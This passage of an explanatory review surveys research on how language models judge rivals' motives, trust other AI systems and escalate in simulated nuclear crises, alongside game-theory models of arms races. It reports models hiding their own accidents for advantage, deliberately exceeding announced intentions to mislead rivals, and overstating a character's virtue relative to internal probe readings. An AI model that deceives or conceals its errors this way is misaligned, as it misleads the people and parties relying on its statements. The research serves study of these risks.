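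Gemma's internal patterns for self-interest and the wish to harm were about as weak as its ratings for them were low, so there was no sign that it was concealing a suspicion. Its ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the internal patterns justified, so it was in effect overstating the doctor's virtue. When the doctor's wish to harm his colleague was explicit in the story, the probe did detect it, and the pattern became as strong as in the texts written to express that motive. Gemma may also represent malice in some way that the probe misses, and Wu and Shi could not examine the Claude models' internal patterns.

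This matters for anyone who relies on a model's advice. A model could describe a rival generously while acting as if the rival were dangerous, but Gemma does not seem to do that. The doctor is fictional, so nobody can know why he acted. People may have judged him too cynically, in which case the model's judgment was better.

### From charity to suspicion

When Wu and Shi added one sentence saying that the insurance employee had a grudge against his colleagues, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned a wish to harm rose from 0–1% to 55–93%. With a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, the share was 0–7%. Wu and Shi describe the model as "charitable by default", meaning that it can attribute malice but does not do so until the story supplies a motive.

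One hypothesis is that models give an unknown party the benefit of the doubt but withdraw it when told that the party is a rival. Suppose a model puts the chance that a neighbour is an expansionist at 2%, and knows that expansionists always build arms and security seekers do so half the time. If the neighbour builds, the estimate rises only to 4%, and the model does not build in response. If the word "rival" in the model's instructions raises the starting estimate to 40%, the same build-up raises it to 57%, and the model builds. A model working for a defence ministry will nearly always know about a rivalry, so it might seldom give the benefit of the doubt where doing so would help most.

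Wu and Shi's results support only part of this. A grudge is real evidence about motive, and people might have become just as suspicious as Gemma did. Wu and Shi did not give them the grudge version, so we cannot tell from the study whether Gemma overreacted. Rivalry also had a milder effect than the grudge. When the two doctors in the story were competing for a job, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose markedly, but the internal pattern for self-interest hardly changed. Someone can want a promotion without wanting to hurt anybody, just as a state can compete for influence without planning an attack.

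Neither this study nor the one by Li and colleagues tested how a model interprets a rival's build-up. No one seems to have published a test in which models interpret the standard stories about hostile attribution, either. Lyu and colleagues came closest by training two models to score people's answers to such stories. The models' scores agreed well with those of trained raters, but a model can recognise suspicion in someone else's answer without interpreting the story suspiciously itself.

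Other studies examine how models assign credit and blame. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test much like the one Li and colleagues later used, in which the model explains a controversial act either as the person who did it or as an observer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares 32 models with people in how they assign responsibility and blame. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) offers some support for default charity. Models tended to explain people's successes by effort or ability and their failures by bad luck or a hard task, but they were less charitable to some social groups than to others.

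### What models assume about other AI systems

A model may also judge another AI system differently than it judges a person. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested this with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others work that out and all guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, which is the best guess when everyone reasons perfectly and expects everyone else to do the same.

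Kim ran 4,200 trials with 28 models. Twenty-one of the models guessed lower against other AI models than against humans, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AI. They apparently expected other AI systems to reason better than people do. Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could guess the same way just from having read that computers are good at game theory.

Expecting a rival to be rational is different from expecting it to be hostile. In an assurance game, a rational rival may build arms or show restraint. The guessing game has only one equilibrium, so it cannot show which choice a model would expect.

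Models also seem to trust some AI systems more than others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions that they could answer correctly alone, then showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label. The labels changed this:

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the model adopted it |
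|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models (a different family) | 6.9% |

The figures for humans and for the same family could be due to chance, but the fall to 6.9% probably was not. A model from one developer may therefore discount what another developer's model tells it, making it harder for the two to reassure each other. The effect mostly disappeared when Soffer and colleagues let the models reason before answering, and all the models were fairly small by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Systems that reason at length may therefore be less prone to it.

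In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent split points between two others. The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but this bias disappeared when the researchers said that the other group was human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm about treating people fairly. If they are right, the norm would protect human rivals from the bias but not AI rivals.

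However, the agents in that experiment lost nothing by giving points away. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including a version in which the agents could keep points. In that version, the median effect of a group label alone fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 among the 12 OpenAI models that had shown a clear effect. Whether the agents had seen group members favour each other over ten rounds of play mattered more than the label. Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no favouritism in live play. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies.

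Chen's results suggest that behaviour can matter more to models than group labels. When the scripted history showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other side too. When one member of the other group had been generous and one member of the agent's own group had been stingy, 11 of the 15 favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest decided by group membership. A capable model might therefore judge a rival by what that rival has done. This would help a rival with a peaceful record, but not one that had already armed out of fear. Even GPT-6 Astra, which was even-handed in live play, responded strongly to a scripted history of two hostile groups.

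Findings like these can go out of date quickly. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with various tasks. All eight rated humans higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. But when asked to bet on one after seeing ten predictions from each, they usually chose the algorithm, often even when the human had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm only 50%. By January 2026, newer models had lost most of the stated preference for humans, and more often rated the algorithm higher. They had also become much better at betting on whichever had the stronger record.

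Small changes in wording can affect results as much as a new generation of models. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each could keep its points or put them into a shared pot. They told some models that the other player was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that it was a copy of themselves. When the instructions told both players to favour the common good, models told they faced a copy gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round, out of 10, than models told they faced another AI agent. When the instructions told both to be selfish, models told they faced a copy gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, none of these differences was larger than 0.7. A single experiment of this kind is therefore a poor basis for predicting how two AI systems will treat each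 other.

### Where these tendencies come from

Models' habits of judgement could come from human writing, from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or from the role their instructions give them. The remedy depends on the cause, because a developer can change the training and an operator can change the instructions, but neither can do much about what people have written.

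Soffer and colleagues think human writing is the most likely source of the favouritism they found. Models have no group to protect, but their training text includes many stories of people who trusted insiders and doubted outsiders. This would explain why models often show the same bias as people, but less strongly. In a 1990 experiment with people, conformity to a wrong answer rose from 32% to 58% when the answer came from the person's own group. Across the three kinds of group that Soffer and colleagues tested, models' conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.7%.

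Human writing less easily explains why models see less malice in a whistleblower than people do. Perhaps people write about whistleblowers more kindly than they think of them. Or the cause may be that developers train assistants to be agreeable, which could also explain why GPT-5.1 nearly always blamed the agent and spared the user, and why Wang and colleagues' agents treated humans fairly. Soffer and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why their models trusted humans. The models may have assumed that unlabeled participants were human, so labeling them as human changed nothing.

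Comparing a model before and after its later training would be the best way to choose between these explanations. Wu and Shi tried this with Gemma, but the earlier version barely used the rating scale. Its ratings of texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite differed by only half a point, while the finished model's differed by more than two. The earlier version's internal pattern for a wish to harm was no stronger than the finished model's, which is a slight reason to doubt that later training removed the malice. The change that Bo and colleagues observed suggests that later training does have an effect, because models reversed their stated preference within about 18 months and human writing as a whole probably did not change that fast.

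The evidence is clearest for the role, because Li and colleagues changed only that. Chen also found that some apparent bias is a kind of performance. When GPT-4.1-mini could not keep any points, it gave all ten to one side in more than half of its choices. Deleting a sentence that said the model would receive nothing reduced this to a quarter, and letting the model keep points reduced it to zero. But a role can only bring out something the model has already learned, such as the idea that a person accused of a mistake makes excuses. A bias that depends on a role is also easy to trigger by accident, since an operator who wants a model to guard a network vigilantly may well tell it that it faces a hostile state.

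Developers could settle some of these questions by publishing more about their training. Soffer and colleagues point out that developers' public documents explain at length how a model should treat its users and which other agents' instructions it should follow, but not how much it should believe another AI system that disagrees with it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model trusts or distrusts other AI systems by design.

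## How language models read their rivals in simulated crises

In a crisis simulation, models or people play the leaders of rival states over several turns. Each player acts on its reading of the other side and then has to deal with the response, so a player that wrongly fears its rival can provoke the behaviour it feared. That cannot happen when a model only explains a failed task from a written account.

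Payne (2026) ran an unusually detailed crisis simulation for *AI Arms and Influence*. Each model had to predict its rival's next action before choosing its own, so Payne could compare the predictions with what the rivals did.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their developers have since released successors to all three. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that Payne based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army.

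In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its rival's credibility, then predicted what the rival would do. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's announcement or action until the turn was over.

The models chose from a list of 30 actions. Payne gave each action a score, which the models could not see. These are some of them:

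| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Make several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
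| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

In all but one of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

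### Whether the models expected too much aggression

Payne measured each model's bias by subtracting its predicted score for the rival's action from the actual score. A positive bias means rivals went further than the model expected.

| Model | Average size of error | Average bias | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
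| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

Of the three models, only Gemini had a clearly negative bias in judging its rivals. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression, and Claude's errors almost cancelled out. The results therefore don't support the idea that models in general expect the worst of their rivals.

Much of GPT-5.2's bias came from sudden jumps it failed to foresee. The 11% of its forecasts that were at least 200 points too low alone add at least 22 points to its average. It also faced harder opponents, since most of its games were against the two more aggressive models. Claude and Gemini played GPT-5.2 equally often, so the difference between those two probably comes more from the models themselves.

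These forecasts were about actions. A model can expect a nuclear threat without thinking its rival wants conquest, because a frightened state might make the same threat. Payne's figures are therefore good evidence against a shared tendency to expect too much aggression, but only indirect evidence about how the models judged motives.

### How rivals interpreted accidents

Payne also tested how models explained an act that nobody had intended. When a side chose an action scored 125 or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of instead carrying out a more extreme one, one to three steps higher on the list. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so its rival saw the action without knowing it was unintended.

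There were 46 such accidents, spread over 18 of the 21 games. In two games, an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice to all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other. The prompts invited models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but no model ever disclosed one. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, Gemini planned to use its new reputation as a "madman" to keep the territory it had gained.

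The models attributed their rivals' accidents to character. After an accident on Claude's side, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns, and that this proved Claude was willing to "shatter international norms". Payne calls this a textbook example of the fundamental attribution error.

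The examples do not show that the models made this error. If every move had a 15% chance of an accident, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so Gemini was right to think that Claude had exceeded its announcements on purpose at least once. When Claude's actions scored above 200, they went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases, far more than accidents could explain, so a rival that blamed Claude's character for another such case would usually have been correct.

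Even so, neither model mentioned the possibility of an accident, although any model that had suffered one had evidence that accidents happened. Payne quotes the models but does not count how often rivals considered this possibility. Models that did not disclose their own accidents were partly responsible for the omission, because they gave their rivals little reason to consider one.

### When restraint invited aggression

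GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played without a deadline against the other two models. It usually announced restraint and then kept its word, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, which is the failure the deterrence model describes. In one game, Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's leaders "lack true resolve" and made a tactical nuclear strike when GPT-5.2 had done no more than announce that it might consider nuclear weapons.

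GPT-5.2 partly misread its opponent. When Claude kept going further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Claude was doing it deliberately. GPT-5.2 sometimes understood its position and still held back. In another game, it wrote that Claude might be "interpreting restraint as weakness" and then continued as before. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation as an end in itself, although outsiders cannot confirm this.

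The same restraint worked well against a rival that shared it. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and hardly any territory changed hands.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved so differently that its rivals misread it in turn. It won six of eight, and the median score of its most extreme action rose from 175 to 900. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. GPT-5.2's peaceful record misled both rivals because it dated from when the model still had time to recover from a loss.

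### Recognising a spiral

In a scenario called First Strike Fear, each side was told that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude, playing against Gemini, doubted the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their original positions. On the fourth turn it wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", called this a security dilemma and de-escalated. Gemini de-escalated too. Claude then slowly increased the pressure and won the game, so it had understood the security dilemma without behaving like a security seeker.

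Gemini played the same scenario against GPT-5.2, and on the fourth turn it launched an all-out nuclear attack, the only one in the tournament that a model chose deliberately. Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2's repeated warnings were cover for final preparations to strike. It had some evidence for this, since by its account GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons, but its instructions had also told it from the start that an attack was coming.

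In a different scenario, Claude, playing against a copy of itself, wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". It then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, reasoning that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked. The scenario already included this reason in a warning to the declining power that backing down would set off challenges around the world.

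A player that recognises a spiral still has to judge whether its rival would stop escalating if the player did. If it thinks the rival would continue, it may see the spiral as a reason to strike harder. Teaching a model about the security dilemma is therefore unlikely to produce restraint unless the model also has reason to expect restraint from its rival.

### What the instructions supplied

Some judgements that look like the models' own came from their instructions. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's leadership profile suggested "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". State Alpha's briefing had already described Beta's leader as erratic, prone to dramatic escalation and dangerously tolerant of risk, though Payne counts GPT-5.2's portrait among those that "emerged organically". Claude dismissed GPT-5.2's leaders as young and inexperienced, which is also how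 State Beta's briefing had described them.

The simulation also showed models a rival's betrayals for longer than other events. Models saw the rival's last five turns, but if the rival took a nuclear action far beyond what it had announced, a note about it stayed in view for ten turns or more. Payne did this to imitate human memory, in which intense events last longest. The note described the action as a major escalation "beyond stated intent", and an accident could produce the same note as a deliberate deception. Some of the models' suspicion therefore came from how Payne designed their memory.

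Every game also had a designated aggressor. In one game, Claude gave this role as its reason for pressing its advantage, and an opponent that judged it expansionist would have been right.

The rules also gave both sides a reason to escalate. In Payne's games, unlike in the assurance game, mutual restraint could only preserve the existing balance, while the side that escalated further gained territory. Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a correct reading of the rival's motives is less likely to bring peace. No action on the menu required both sides' agreement to take effect, so a model that wanted a mutual withdrawal had to withdraw first and risk losing territory.

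Payne answers part of this criticism by noting that each model played both states and that the three behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between them. But the instructions may well explain why all three escalated so far, and they make it impossible to know what a model would have assumed about a rival it had no information about. The deadlines raise a similar problem because they came with different stories. A model that believes its government is about to fall may escalate whether or not it has a deadline.

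### Goals or training text

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found much less escalation when they gave the models no goals. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes a game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models could make any move they could describe. In the first version, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

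League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The two sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations, even though the spiral model suggests that such a build-up would frighten Blue. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

This suggests that the models reacted fairly mildly to a rival's new weapons and fought only when one side had orders to win. In that case Red really was expansionist, so reading its motives more accurately would not have removed the conflict. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also added the weapons themselves, so it is unclear whether Blue saw them as Red's choice. They acknowledge that their games, unlike Payne's, had no set goals and no menu, and that they do not know which difference mattered.

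The political scientists Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training data in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026). They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore get a distorted picture of how leaders think. They conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave.

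An older experiment gives their explanation some support. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had suggested the same cause in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, and they included a version of GPT-4 from before its training as an assistant. Even when the simulation began peacefully, about 7% of this version's actions were nuclear, compared with 0.2% or less for the four finished assistants. This fits the explanation because the unfinished model was closer to its training text, but it was also bad at following instructions, which may account for some of the difference.

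Training text cannot explain why the same model behaves so differently from one game to the next. GPT-5.2 had the same training when it stayed passive against a copy of itself for 40 turns as when it used nuclear weapons to beat a deadline. It is more likely that models learn how to escalate from their training text, and that a game's goals and rules determine whether they do.

League and Dawson also noticed that a model can follow its training text instead of using judgement. In a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way is not assessing its rival's intentions at all, and a scenario that resembles the Cold War may produce the same behaviour.

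### Earlier simulations and later corrections

Worry about escalation began largely with an experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Copies of one model ran eight nations, each choosing daily from 27 possible actions for two weeks. All five models tested built up their armed forces, even in the peaceful scenario, although they could have disarmed. In one run, GPT-3.5 described a neighbour's new nuclear weapons as a threat to its security and responded with a full nuclear attack. This looks like a spiral, but the researchers had given some nations the goal of changing the world order, so some of the fear may have been justified.

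In another 2024 experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same crisis scenario near Taiwan to 107 national security experts and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The researchers told some players that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo, which changed the responses of the experts and both models. The models could therefore use information about a rival's intentions, but they did not have to infer those intentions.

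Later studies make escalation look less like a fixed trait of language models. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tested simple changes meant to reduce escalation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced its escalation score by up to 48%. Asking it to write about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57%.

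In a third change, more relevant to misread intentions, Elbaum and Panter added a short note saying, among other things, that adversaries may find offensive capabilities threatening and may misinterpret what a state does. The note states the central idea of the security dilemma, but it reduced the score by only 8%. Bell and Quek's prompts had similarly little effect on people. The request to think about de-escalation probably reduced the score more because the model was following a strong hint about what to choose. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model with ten runs per change, so their figures are imprecise.

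*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with groups of students who played the same simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one over Greenland. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned about adversaries. Their choices still became more severe from the first round to the second, as the students' did.

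Models may even act too trusting to stand in for some governments. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an Arctic crisis game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO military representatives. Experts on Russia found the model's moves plausible but too rational, and thought they lacked the deep suspicion with which Russian leaders interpret even well-meant Western actions. The model's restraint was partly due to the prompt, which penalised escalation.

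Other researchers have used large sets of single questions instead of games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, put 400 foreign policy scenarios to several models. Its paper *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some models favoured escalation much more than others, and that all of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

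A newer benchmark from CSIS and the company Scale AI, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy from eight models. In the questions about crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. GPT-5.2 was one of the eight, so its behavior in Payne's deadline games reflects those games more than its usual advice. When asked whether a state should try to get nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always favor arming.

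On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be justified, since the two countries have different forces and doctrines. A model that recommends threats more readily to North Korea may also be more likely to expect them from North Korea, but Jensen and colleagues did not test that.

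The researchers found two weaknesses that affect the other experiments too. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions, so one game between two models may be a poor guide to the next. A fixed menu can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation on certain conditions. One would expect a cautious security seeker to offer conditional cooperation, which the original menu had left out.

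### An experiment to isolate misread intent

League and Dawson propose to find the source of escalation by using the same model version and scenario throughout while varying whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu of actions. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. The experiment is worth running, but it would not show whether models misread harmless rivals, because a model can escalate while judging its rival correctly. To test for misreading, the experimenter has to give the model evidence that supports a definite answer about the rival's intentions.

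The rival should be a script, so that the experimenters know its motives. The model would first read short case files on 40 earlier rivals whose motives later became known. Four were expansionists, and all four had built up their forces. The other 36 were security seekers, and 18 of them had built up their forces out of fear. The model would then see a new rival build up its forces and estimate the chance that it is an expansionist. The correct estimate is about 18%, since 4 of the 22 rivals that built up their forces were expansionists. Case files are better than stated percentages because a capable model could put the percentages into Bayes' rule without judging anything.

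The experimenter would tell the model the payoffs of the assurance game and that security seekers will hold back in the next round. The model would give its estimate and then choose whether to build. The experimenter would then change one thing at a time.

| What the experimenter changes | Correct estimate | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | Restrain |
| Being caught unarmed is worth −6 instead of 0 | 18% | Build |
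| The instructions call the other state "the rival" | 18% | Restrain |
| The payoffs become those of the prisoner's dilemma | 18% | Build |
| 12 of the 40 earlier rivals were expansionists | 46% | Build |
| 32 of the 36 security seekers had built | 11% | Restrain |

The first four rows contain the same evidence, so the estimate should stay the same. A model that builds more often when being caught unarmed has worse consequences, but still says 18%, is being cautious, whereas it is misreading if the word "rival" raises its estimate. The evidence changes in the last two rows, so a model that still answers 18% there has not understood the files.

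A further version would test for the actor–observer asymmetry. The model would advise the state that carried out the buildup, and estimate the probability that an outsider with the same files should assign to that state being expansionist. The correct answer would still be 18%. A lower estimate would mean that the model judges its own side more kindly than it judges other states.

The experimenter could use the same method to test whether a model accounts for accidents. Suppose the files show that 10% of all moves go further than intended, that expansionists also exceed their announcements on purpose half the time, and that security seekers never do so on purpose. If one rival in ten is an expansionist and the new rival exceeds its announcement once, the probability that it is an expansionist is 38%. An estimate that left out accidents would be 100%.

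Models may not act on the beliefs they state, as Bo and colleagues found, so the experimenter should also have the model bet points on the rival's motives. The scenario should not resemble the Cold War, so that the model cannot repeat history. It could involve two companies whose security agents probe each other's networks. The model should sometimes be free to propose its own action, because a fixed set of options leaves no room for a conditional offer, whether it is a long menu or only the choice between attacking and waiting used in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026).

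The experiment would need many different stories. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times only measures the same bias more precisely, and repeating one story has a similar drawback. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misreadings from 30% to 45% of cases at the usual significance level, the experimenter would need about 160 stories for each condition. The experiment should also include several models, and people for comparison.

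It would make sense to replace the script with a second model only after these tests. The two models would play for several turns, both instructed only to stay safe. Neither would be expansionist, but neither would be told that about the other. If each model's estimate of the chance that the other was expansionist rose faster than the evidence justified, misreading would be driving the arms race. If the estimates stayed accurate and the models armed anyway, the cause would be their situation.

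## Spirals that need no mistake about motives

Two AI systems can judge each other's motives as well as the evidence allows and still attack each other. Each may fear that the other will attack out of fear, and neither needs a false belief to act on that fear. The theories of how this happens come mostly from nuclear strategy and economics, and they suggest that removing bias from AI systems would leave much of the danger in place.

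### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

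Schelling turns this into an assurance game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking alone 0.5, being attacked while holding back −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If q is the chance that the other side attacks, holding back is worth (1 − q) − 0.5q on average and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is below one half.

He then gives each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or a mechanical failure. In this case, fear of the other's fear either adds nothing to the danger or makes war certain. If the chance is 20% on both sides, neither has a reason to strike first, and each knows this about the other, so the risk stays at 20%. If the chance is 60% on one side, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first foresees this and attacks too.

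This is fairly good news for AI systems that can calculate and know the odds, because fear alone would not push them into war. But Schelling found that an imperfect warning system brings the gradual spiral back. Such a system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off retaliation for an attack that never happened. A side that grows more afraid will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely. This puts the other side in more danger, so it does the same.

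Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half the chance it sees of the other side doing so. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 10%. If each adds the other's full chance, they keep rising.

An AI agent that guards a network has a threshold of this kind, since it must decide how suspicious an event has to be before it strikes back. Two well-informed agents could each lower their threshold for good reasons and end up more likely to attack each other by accident. Schelling noted that an agreement between rivals to raise their thresholds would be hard to enforce, because the threshold depends on instructions for interpreting evidence, not on visible equipment. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since a rival that can tell seagulls from bombers is less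 likely to attack by mistake.

### How a few aggressors can make everyone build

Schelling's players know how dangerous the other side is. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that when each side knows only its own inclination to arm, even a tiny chance of facing an aggressor can make an arms race certain. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) presents a simpler version of their model.

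Each side has a private cost of building, c. The other side knows only that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A side that builds alone gains 0.1, and a side that holds back while the other builds loses d. If p is the chance that the other side builds, then:

- building is worth 0.1(1 − p) − c
- holding back is worth −pd

A side builds when c is at most 0.1(1 − p) + pd. A side whose cost is below 0.1 would build even if it were sure its rival would not, and 10% of possible rivals are like that. A side that knows this should put p at 10% or more. If d = 1, it then builds if its cost is below 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Its rival can work this out too, which raises p to 19% and the cutoff to 0.271. The cutoff keeps rising in this way through the two sides' reasoning alone, before either has built anything.

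| Loss if only the other side builds (d) | Would build in any case | After one step | After two steps | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 15.6% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 24.4% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 100% |

For values of d up to 1, the final share is 0.1 / (1.1 − d). The climb stops because some sides have a cost above d and would rather suffer the loss than build. Half of all possible rivals are like that when d is 0.5, but none are when d reaches 1, so every side builds.

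Making aggressors rarer does not help much once d is that high. If a side gained only 0.01 by being the only one to build, just 1% of sides would build regardless of what the other side did, but with d = 1 everyone would still end up building. Reducing d works better, for instance by giving each side a defence that survives the other's build-up.

The result depends on costs being spread out. If 10% of rivals were expansionists and the other 90% were identical security seekers, as in the simplest assurance game, the security seekers could all hold back. Spreading out the costs removes the gap between the two groups, so there is always another side only slightly more reluctant than the last one to build, and the last one's decision is enough to persuade it to build too.

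Neither side in this model misjudges the other. At d = 1 each expects the other to build, and it does. An observer could not infer motives from the build-up, because the 10% who wanted an advantage and the 90% who were afraid all built.

Better reasoning might even make matters worse. A person who stops after one step expects 19% of rivals to build, and will hold back with a cost of 0.3. A system with the same cost that follows the argument to its end will build. In Kim's guessing game, most models expected other AI systems to reason through more steps than people do. We don't know whether models would treat an arms race the same way, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that more capable systems will be less likely to build.

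Talking can break the chain, even though either side can lie without penalty. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each side first says "Hawk" or "Dove". Moderately reluctant sides care most about matching what the other does, so they say "Hawk". The most reluctant sides say "Dove", and so do the most aggressive, which hope to catch the other side unarmed. If both say "Hawk", both hold back, since each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive. If the messages differ, both build. If both say "Dove", the reluctant sides hold back and accept a small risk that the other is an aggressor.

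This works because it removes the middling sides, who passed the fear along, from the group that says "Dove". It also requires the gain from building alone to be very small. If that gain is 0.001 and d is 1.1, then without messages everyone builds, but with them both sides hold back about 82% of the time. But both sides must give the words the same rather odd meaning, and systems from different developers would have no obvious reason to do so.

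### Suspicion that the evidence supports

When one side visibly builds up its forces, the other can treat this as evidence of the first side's motives and grow more suspicious. Jervis blamed this largely on psychology. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that suspicion can grow without any bias, because a build-up is more likely to come from an expansionist.

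In Kydd's model, states do not know whether a rival is greedy or whether the rival thinks they are greedy. A security seeker that trusts its rival can hold back, but one that fears its rival builds arms. Greedy states build arms too, so a build-up rightly makes an observer more suspicious, even if the rival was only afraid. The observer's increased fear makes it more likely to build arms itself, and if it does, the rival can correctly conclude that the observer is more likely to be greedy than it had thought.

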